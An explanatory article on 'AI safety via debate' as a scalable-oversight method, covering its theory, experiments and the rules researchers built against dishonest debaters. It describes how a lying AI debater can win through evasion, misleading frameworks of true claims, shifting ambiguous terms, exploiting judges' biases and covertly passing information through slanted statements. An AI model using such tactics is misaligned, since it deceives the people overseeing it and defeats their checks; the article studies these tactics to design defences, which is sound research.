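# Defending a false position in debate: whether truth or error has the advantage, and whether rules can favour honesty

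## Debate before a judge who knows less than the debaters

In research on artificial intelligence, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue over a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check unaided. The proposal depends on a debater with the true answer usually beating one with a false answer, even when the judge could not have told the two answers apart alone. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this is likely, and about how far the rules of a debate can make it more so.

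An honest debater defends the true answer and says only what it believes. A dishonest debater defends a false answer that it chose or that an experimenter assigned. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model.

### The rules of the game

The basic game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
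4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. Each debater aims only to win, and whatever one side gains the other loses.

This kind of debate is a zero-sum game. The judge needs to know what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding whoever said "the most useful true thing".

The running example is a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might feel sure after each of these statements, but would be wrong to feel sure after most of them. The debate therefore stops only when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Two further conventions distinguish the game from a student debating contest. A debater needs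 to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, and a debater who switches to a better answer partway through, such as Hawaii, loses because the objection to the original answer stood.

The exchange about passports covers only one of the many points that a full comparison of Alaska and Bali would need. Debate relies on this narrowing, known as recursion. The debaters argue about one disputed sub-claim, then one disputed part of it, until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If these two counts add up to her wrong total, at least one of them is also wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits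 they disagree over a single number. The judge, who could never have counted all the primes, only has to test whether that number is prime and whether Alice's counts add up. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the same intuition for ordinary arguments, with debaters focusing on individual flaws until a person can judge them directly. It is much less clear that an argument about economics or medicine can be split as cleanly.

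Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled the game formally in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their model, a designer cannot change the state of the world or the checks a judge can carry out, but can set the permitted answers, the legal statements at each point, when the debate ends, which check the judge performs, and the payoffs. The two debaters' payoffs range from −1 to +1 and always sum to zero. They call a debate "truth-promoting" if debaters who play as well as possible end up with only true answers.

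Debaters play "as well as possible" when they are at an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same average payoff, which is called the value of the game. Once the two answers are fixed, the debate has a value under the given rules and judge, and a debater able to look far enough ahead would know it before the debate began. Honesty has the advantage if the value is higher for true answers. Real debaters do not look that far ahead, which limits what any experiment can show, since a dishonest side may lose only because it did not find its best strategy.

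### Why a verdict can train an AI system

Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but when they can't, the model learns to sound right. In debate, the judge gives a verdict instead of a rating, and only after an equally capable opponent has had the chance to point out what is wrong. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The debates take place during training, and afterwards a user can ask the model for its answer directly.

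*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that used the judge's verdict as a training reward. One model played both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions, and a weaker model judged each exchange by voting eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the effects of debate training. They reasoned that anyone who has a key should train on it, and they want debate for tasks that have none, such as summarising very long documents, open-ended research, or weighing one value against another.

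No debaters yet far exceed human ability across the board, so experimenters have to create the gap between debater and judge. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. In this setup, called an information gap, the debaters see some evidence, such as a picture or a story, that the judge does not. In their own small test, the evidence was an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels, which the two debaters had taken turns revealing. Other experimenters let the judge see everything and pair it with stronger debaters, or give only the debaters a tool such as a calculator. An information gap is easy to set up and measure, but it makes the judge depend on the debaters for facts, which is a different weakness from being unable to follow a hard argument whose premises are all in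 view.

### What counts as an advantage

Reports that debate "works" can mean at least three things: that the honest debater wins more than half the time, that the judge does better with a debate than alone, or that the judge does better with a debate than with a single adviser.

The honest win rate, written *h*, is the share of debates that the honest debater wins. When one side always has the true answer and the other a false one, it equals the judge's accuracy. Let a win pay +1 and a loss −1. The honest debater then earns on average

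*h* × (+1) + (1 − *h*) × (−1) = 2*h* − 1,

and the dishonest debater earns the negative of that. Break-even is at one half. At *h* = 0.6 the honest debater averages +0.2 and the dishonest one −0.2, so training on these verdicts would push a model towards honesty. (The DeepMind scheme, with its 0.75 and 0.25, is the same thing on a scale from 0 to 1.)

If this judge would have been right 70% of the time after reading the question alone, the debate has lowered the judge's accuracy by ten percentage points, even though the honest debater's average score is still positive. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a popular misconception leaves unaided judges right only 30% of the time, and debate raises that to 45%. The judges do better, but the honest debater now averages −0.1, and a model trained on the verdicts would learn to defend the misconception.

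Real judges show a similar split. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate. When the judge was the AI model Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly misses the usual threshold of statistical significance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that debate made the judge less accurate, even though the honest side won almost four debates in five, for an average payoff of about +0.58. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%. Debate helped them a lot, but the honest debater's average payoff was only about +0.15.

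Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced a condition called consultancy to compare with debate. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of two answers and replies to the judge's questions, with no opponent to contradict it. The experimenters assign the consultant the true answer half of the time and the false answer the other half. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the person giving feedback has only one expert to ask, and that expert may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a situation with the same structure.

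Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Suppose consultants are equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and a judge believes the honest ones 80% of the time and the dishonest ones 60% of the time. The judge's accuracy is then the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, whatever the question. An experimenter could therefore correctly report that debate beat consultancy, by 60% to 55%, when the same judge would have scored 70% with no help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and also report how well judges do when they answer on their own.

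Comparing debate with the judge alone also has a defect when there is an information gap. The judge alone has not seen the evidence, and debaters reveal parts of it, so some of the improvement may come from the facts rather than the arguing. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In nine out of ten debates, they had started within five percentage points of 50%. For judges like these, comparing the honest win rate with 50% is much the same as comparing it with the judge alone, who would be right about half the time. The two comparisons give different results once the judge has some knowledge of the subject or some prejudice about it.

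Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, go further and argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to train honest systems. They instead measure how much more reward an AI system gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The two measures can differ when a single adviser may argue for either answer and the judge believes whatever it says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent, even though the model would have received the same reward for lying. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the two measures are equivalent, because a judge who believes one side must disbelieve the other. The honest win rate is therefore the first figure to check when asking which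 side has the advantage, while the judge's unaided accuracy helps show whether the debate is worth holding.

### Who picks the false answer

In the original proposal, both debaters choose what to argue for and may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. The hope is that in equilibrium both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In most experiments, however, one debater is assigned the true answer and the other a false one. Irving and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that if the honest side wins against every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to optimal play would adopt it.

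Assigning sides changes what the experiment measures, however. Experimenters assign false answers to easy and hard questions alike, whereas a capable model choosing its own answers is mostly wrong on the hard ones. Kenton and colleagues found in their 2024 study that judges caught a consultant's wrong answer less often when the consultant had chosen it than when it had been told to defend it, and the researchers suspect that this is because of the difficulty of the questions. A model that has chosen a false answer may also believe it, in which case it is mistaken rather than deceptive. Developers also train most current models to be honest, which may make them bad at lying when told to. All of this suggests that assigning sides makes the honest debater look somewhat stronger than it is.

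Some formats fall in between. In open debate, as Kenton and colleagues call it, one debater defends the answer the model prefers and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also drops the obligation to oppose. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and both can win or both can lose. The paper's consultant likewise defends its own solution, so that consultancy does not look bad merely because the consultant had to argue for an answer it would reject. In such a format there may be no dishonest debater, so the judge's accuracy can no longer be read as the rate at which honest debaters win.

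### Three views of where the advantage lies

Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest debater the advantage. An opposing view is that a dishonest debater can gain the advantage by controlling what the debate is about and the terms both sides use. A third view is that neither truth nor error starts with an advantage, and that the result depends on which arguments the rules allow and which strategies the debaters use. This view fits both Kovařík and Carey's model and the model in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025).

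## The case that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues treat "harder to lie than to refute a lie" as an empirical claim, which could hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. They expect it to hold because a false claim about something complicated depends on smaller claims, at least one of which must also be false. The liar has to defend all of them, while the opponent chooses which one to attack. The liar's defence depends on still smaller claims, so the debaters can repeat the process until they reach one that the judge can settle.

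### Following a lie down to a single number

In a small version of the prime-counting game, Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). If Bob simply answered "eight", a judge who cannot count that far could not tell who was right. So the debaters split the disputed range again and again, as before.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
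|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 4 in 1–10, 5 in 11–20 |
| 11–20 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 11–15, 2 in 16–20 |
| 11–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 11–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | nothing left to divide |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. To reach this verdict, the judge has checked four additions and whether one number is prime.

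Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming that 12 is prime, but she could not have got rid of it. Let *c* be her count for a range and *t* the true count, with subscripts for the two halves. If her halves add up, then

*c* − *t* = (*c*₁ − *t*₁) + (*c*₂ − *t*₂).

The left side is 1, so the two brackets cannot both be zero, and Bob can always point to a wrong half. If Alice's halves don't add up to her total, the judge sees it immediately. An honest Alice who says "eight" cannot lose under the same procedure, because every half that Bob disputes leads to a number she has right. Doubling the range adds only one division.

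Irving and colleagues also tried the idea in ordinary language. Two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and a third person, who cannot see it, judges. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, cannot admit it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, which is enough to check many statements about colour. If Alice misstates a colour, Bob can reveal that pixel, and if he doesn't, he has in effect agreed with her. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest side tended to win, though Irving and colleagues gave no win rates. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, since inventing a detailed lie is hard work.

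### Go, and what a perfect debate could decide

The proposal is based on an analogy with the board game Go. A strong program such as AlphaZero can name the best move in a position, but a beginner can't tell whether it is right. If a second copy of the program replies with a countermove and the two copies play to the end of the game, the beginner only has to count the score. Whether the original move was best depends on every possible continuation, and a single game shows only one. That game is still evidence about the others, because both players looked for better moves at every turn.

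Irving and colleagues make the comparison precise with a theorem. They replace the judge with a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. The program outputs 1 if it sides with Alice. Suppose first that only Alice speaks. She can win if

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

or in words, if there is a statement *x* that satisfies the judge. Questions of this kind form the class NP, in which an answer may be hard to find but is easy to check once someone has found it. Now let Bob reply:

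∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

There must now be a statement *x* such that, for all replies *y*, the judge still sides with Alice. Each further exchange adds another pair of symbols:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

"There is" describes Alice's turns, because she needs only one good statement, and "for all" describes Bob's, because her position has to survive whatever he says. In the prime game, there must be a pair of counts that holds up for all choices of half.

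If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That equivalence was already a textbook result, and the theorem follows from it because a debate plays the formula out. For every problem in PSPACE there is therefore a polynomial-time judge under which optimal debate gives the right answer. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided that a description of its state stays short. To debate such a simulation, Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

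In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts the computation or gives the location of one bad step. The judge reads the location and checks that step against its two inputs. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. They also proved that, for any problem a debate of polynomial length can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

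Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect machine learning to produce debaters that can solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does establish that, given perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, the judge's limited computing power need not limit what the judge can get right.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not sustain a useful argument, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment, the digit game mentioned earlier, on MNIST, a standard collection of images. They first trained the judge to guess digits from a few random pixels. Between them, the debaters then revealed four or six pixels. They could reveal only non-black pixels, which belong to the written stroke, and could not misreport them.

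The researchers ran the game in two versions. In one, the liar had to name its digit at the start, and it won if the judge scored that digit higher than the other debater's. In the other, the liar named no digit and won if the judge guessed wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, liar names no digit | Honest win rate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
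| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater did well even though the scoring favoured the liar. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest debater a great deal, because it could then choose pixels that counted against that digit.

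The digit game tests whether true evidence chosen by an honest debater outweighs true evidence chosen to mislead. It has less to do with the prime-counting argument than it may seem to, because nobody divides a claim into parts or catches anyone in a false statement. Apart from the digit itself, the liar cannot say anything false. Irving and colleagues explain the result by saying that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. The lies that did succeed were mostly 8s and 9s, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The researchers suspect that the ban on revealing black pixels was responsible, because an honest debater could not point to the gap where an 8 would have had ink.

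The debaters in this experiment were also a search program rather than trained models. The program tried thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely while doing so. The debaters were therefore closer to the perfect debaters of the theorem than to anything that training was likely to produce.

### What the argument takes for granted

The prime game works because a wrong total always has a wrong part. Irving and colleagues give a case where this fails, in which the debaters simulate a process with some randomness at each step, such as the weather. A dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the end result is extremely improbable, which leaves Bob with no bad step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play that version. They have a similar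 worry about questions that depend on many pieces of weak evidence. Examining one piece works perfectly if the pieces combine by something like addition, but it is unclear whether it works otherwise. The parts must also be definite enough to be wrong. Alice had to give numbers, but a debater using ordinary language can often claim to have meant something else.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the true counts, which for large ranges means solving the problem that the judge could not. This assumption can fail badly with real debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a dishonest debater can use little computation to force an honest one to solve an intractable problem.

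The dispute must ultimately rest on something neither side can fake, which is arithmetic in the prime game and a pixel in the image games. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

The judge also has to vote against a debater caught in a false statement, however small. After Bob has shown that 15 is not prime, the judge knows that one of Alice's statements was wrong, but still hasn't counted the primes up to 20 and has only Alice's unchallenged claim that there are four up to 10. A judge who ignored the rules and voted for the likelier total might not be much better at picking the right one than before. The exposed error settles the debate only because the rules make Alice lose for it and because she tied each of her counts to the next. Irving and colleagues expect some people to find this rule unnatural.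 If a debater makes one moving point and one weak point, and the opponent refutes the weak one, a judge may be tempted to go on believing the moving one.

However, the judge does not need to understand everything. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Alice says a certain lemma is the first mistake. By saying "first" she has accepted everything before it, so Bob can show that the lemma follows from statements she accepts. The judge can check that inference without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether people can do this reliably and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

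One recent experiment gives some reason for concern about human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example with needless jargon, extra length or disguised fallacies. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used such a technique, and they chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%).

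The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of how much ordinary rhetoric sways judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the rewritten version. The experiment therefore shows that style can sway a judge when nobody points it out, but not whether an opponent free to respond could have undone the effect.

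### Who gets the last word

The shrinking dispute ends with a claim that the judge can check. If a debate never reaches such a claim, and each side always has a convincing reply, the winner may simply be whoever speaks last. Irving and colleagues accept that debate has failed if every new statement swings the judge to the other side until the end. They propose to measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If speaking order matters, the debaters could speak simultaneously, or debate the question twice and reverse the order the second time.

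The order of moves mattered in the digit game. When the liar had not named a digit, the honest debater won 68.4% of four-pixel games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. When the liar had to name a digit, the gap shrank to about three percentage points. Kovařík and Carey showed that the second debater is never at a disadvantage in a family of such games where each statement reveals one true feature of the world. They also showed that once the debate is long enough for either side to reveal every relevant feature, the order stops mattering and the true answer wins.

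Evidence from judges of ordinary arguments is mixed on whether speaking last helps. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, favoured the side that spoke last. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in people, who were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, they used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories themselves.

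Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, tried to defend honesty without assuming that disputes can be narrowed to something checkable. Unlike the theorem's judge, who is slow but never wrong, Demski's judge makes mistakes and can be manipulated, but corrects a mistake after hearing a good enough explanation. Demski calls an argument that defeats a proposal a "defeater". A clever system could invent a misleading defeater for almost any proposal, so Demski assumes that every misleading argument has a defeater of its own. The extra rounds of debate then correct the judge's errors, and Demski expects such a debate to solve only problems in NP.

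Demski worried that a debater who was losing honestly would keep making things up in the hope of getting the last word. The proposed remedy was to score each statement as it came. A debater would gain 1 point for an apparently decisive counterargument, its target would lose 2, and conceding would cost nothing further. Let *p* be the chance that the debate stops before the opponent can reply, and suppose that the opponent refutes every false statement it has time to answer. If the penalty were only 1 point, a false counterargument would earn on average

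1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*,

which is always better than the zero for conceding. With a penalty of 2 points it earns

1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is negative as long as the debate is more likely than not to continue. If both debaters expect honesty from each other, neither gains by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's essay that the honest equilibrium might not be the only one. If true arguments also have convincing but misleading replies, the first debater can lie, and the second may concede at once because it expects to lose 2 points by objecting. Shah argued that if every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule can single out honesty. If instead some true arguments have no convincing reply, and the debate is long enough to reach them, the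 honest debater gets the last word under the ordinary zero-sum rules. Demski conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer the new scoring, but still thought that misleading replies might always exist and be harder to find than honest ones. Honesty's advantage would then depend on how training goes, and Demski admitted that it would be hard to become confident in such an assumption.

Shah and Demski also disagreed about whether a dishonest debater has to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. Shah argued that an honest first debater with a finite, checkable argument always wins, because each challenge brings the debate closer to something the judge can verify. Demski replied with the example of a debater who claims that 2 + 2 is 5. Asked which step of the opponent's proof is wrong, this debater says it doesn't know and offers its own proof instead, which is that 2 + 3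 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less. It can defend 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way, by appealing to 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without ever reaching a sum the judge can check. Shah preferred rules under which both sides make a claim and each must attack a specific part of the other's argument.

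## How a dishonest debater gains by choosing what is argued about

Shah's case for honesty works only if the honest debater can force the dispute down to one specific claim. In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics questions and found that a liar could often prevent this. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the liars' tactics and the rules the team devised against them.

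### Experts arguing about physics before laypeople

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and melting doesn't change the weight of the ice. The meltwater therefore fills exactly the space the cube took up below the surface.

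The debaters understood the physics well and the judges did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often get wrong and that no single argument settles. Barnes and Christiano explained in *Debate update* (December 2020) that judges in later debates had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

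At first the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team worried that these workers were rushing, so it brought in clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team then gave up on statistical comparisons with unaided judges and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They reasoned that if honesty had a systematic advantage, it should be obvious. They became convinced that free-text debate would not reach this target, so they began looking for tactics that beat the honest side and for rules to stop them.

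Barnes and colleagues published no win rates, and most of the later debates took place within the team. Their findings show how a determined person can win with a wrong answer, but not how often this happens.

### Evasion

In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question for the honest side. Judges found it hard to track which questions each side had answered, and many debates turned into both sides repeating the most persuasive parts of their arguments.

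A more careful reader might not have done much better. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The listener can't tell which alleged mistake to examine, but the debaters know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

The team's answer was to build recursion into the rules:

1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, each with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters.
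2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

A debater can no longer ignore an objection and must either concede it, which makes it part of their own argument, or challenge it, in which case it may decide the whole debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

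The researchers also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge can then accept anything both sides agree on, and should vote against a debater caught misleading. Barnes and colleagues accept that the assumption may be false. They argue that it does no harm to the equilibrium, because honesty is still the best strategy if judges who make the assumption prefer it to every dishonest strategy. They were less sure that the assumption is harmless in training, since a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a dishonest model no credit for becoming slightly more honest.

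### A misleading framework made of true statements

Recursion finds false claims, but a dishonest debater may not need to make any. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer.

Suppose the ice in the cube weighs 90 grams and takes up 100 cubic centimetres, and the air bubble inside it takes up another 50. The cube floats with 90 cubic centimetres below the waterline, made up of 50 of ice and 40 of air. A liar arguing that the water level will fall could point out that the 40 cubic centimetres of air will escape, and that the 50 of ice will shrink to 45 as they melt. Both statements are true, and together they suggest that the volume below the waterline will shrink by 45 cubic centimetres. The liar has left out the ice above the waterline, which adds 45 cubic centimetres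 of water when it melts.

An honest debater who can only attack this case has no false premise to attack, because the air does escape and the ice does shrink. The debater can object to the conclusion, but has to use the liar's terms to explain what the argument leaves out, and the judge has seen only one way of thinking about the problem. If the honest debater can also present a case, it can start from the weight of the cube, which gives the judge a simpler route to the right answer.

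This fits the team's impression, which they did not measure, that debates seemed to go worse for honesty when the liar made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it than when the roles were reversed. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had also warned them that attacking and building a case are not equally easy in competitive debating. They therefore made the rules symmetrical. Both debaters speak at the same time, build a case and attack the other's.

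Two competing cases don't fully solve the problem, because the honest debater must still choose one of the liar's claims to pursue, and all of them may be true. Barnes and Christiano later added to every round the question of which overall answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and use it to explain what the liar left out. The rules also changed from judging whether a claim is true to judging which of two answers is better, because it is unclear what counts as true for some statements, such as "The King of France is bald".

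The extra question gives the honest side a chance to make its point, but the judge still has to understand that point. Kovařík and Carey had considered a similar remedy, a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, and warned that such a debate could be harder to judge than the original question.

In the most fiercely contested formats of competitive debating, debaters often don't debate the announced topic at all, according to Ethan Elasky, a former competitor who now studies AI debate. He was commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), which recommends that AI researchers borrow rules from American policy debate, a school and college contest. However, nobody designed those contests mainly to find the truth. Barnes told Filan that people have hardly tried to design the rules of human debate in general for truthfulness, so its poor record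 is weak evidence about what better rules could do.

A debater can keep some control over framing even when the debate reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater that slants its statements too slightly to lose the debate, and by slanting them passes the judge information about an unrelated question.

### Ambiguity and the iceberg

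Rules that make debaters commit to short, separate claims give a liar another opportunity, because a claim taken out of context can have several meanings and a 250-character limit leaves little room to define terms.

One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the edge of the tub. With the same figures as for the ice cube, the volumes below the waterline, in cubic centimetres, are:

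| | Ice | Air | Ice and air together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air escapes | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| After the air escapes | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The liar claims that the iceberg's displacement increases and that, if it does, the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first claim is true, because the displacement rises from 50 to 90. But the second claim is then false, because the extra ice only takes the place of the air. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the second claim would be true, but the first is false, because the total stays at 90.

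No single meaning supports both X and the step from X to Y, but the liar never has to choose one. The liar can claim to have meant the ice when the honest debater challenges X, and the whole iceberg when the debater challenges the step from X to Y. Philosophers call a similar move the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

Barnes and colleagues found several meanings beyond these two, so the honest debater couldn't simply ask which of the two the liar meant. "Displacement" could also refer to the volume of ice under water or to the volume of water that the ice's weight pushes aside, and it could include displaced air. The judge can't penalise ambiguity itself, because the honest debater will inevitably be ambiguous too. Honest debaters sometimes managed to explain the trick to the judge, but not reliably, and the team expected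 this to be harder with less familiar concepts.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need before the debate began. She told Filan this was hopeless because the debate could go in far too many directions. A conversation with Chelsea Voss, a colleague who had worked on a similar idea in complexity theory, led to a better solution, which was to put the question to a version of the opponent that has no access to what happened next.

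In cross-examination, a debater picks an earlier statement and questions a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. The copy doesn't know which step of its argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning.

- If it says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y.
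- If it says the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes and does not sink.
- If it refuses to answer, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasive replies.

The liar could also have the copy answer at random. But the rules let the honest debater put the same question to about ten fresh copies and choose which answers to show the judge. If each copy is equally likely to give either answer, the chance that all ten agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 500, so the honest debater will almost always have two contradictory answers to show. If the copies lean strongly towards one answer, the honest debater can plan its attack around that answer. This is easier because both debaters are meant to be copies of one AI model with shared internal workings, so each should be able to predict what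 the other will say.

*Writeup* reports that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, again without win rates, but the theoretical gain is clearer. When a computation's state is too large for the judge to read, a case that Irving and colleagues' theorem excludes, a liar can describe the midpoint so vaguely that some readings fit the start of the computation and others fit the end, but none fits both. The honest debater then can't say which half contains the error. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the liar from the start of the debate about individual bits of the state, which holds the liar to one version. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true. With cross-examination, the class of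 problems that ideal debaters can settle grows from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

Experimenters can't copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for a copy. In one, if a debater's answer surprises the opponent, the debater must confirm it, and the two then replay the debate from the earlier point. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking for replays. In another, each side has two members, one of whom waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and Alice's team wins if the guess is right. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a commenter on the write-up pointed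 out that a debater who expects to lose should always demand the test, because a blind guess is right half of the time.

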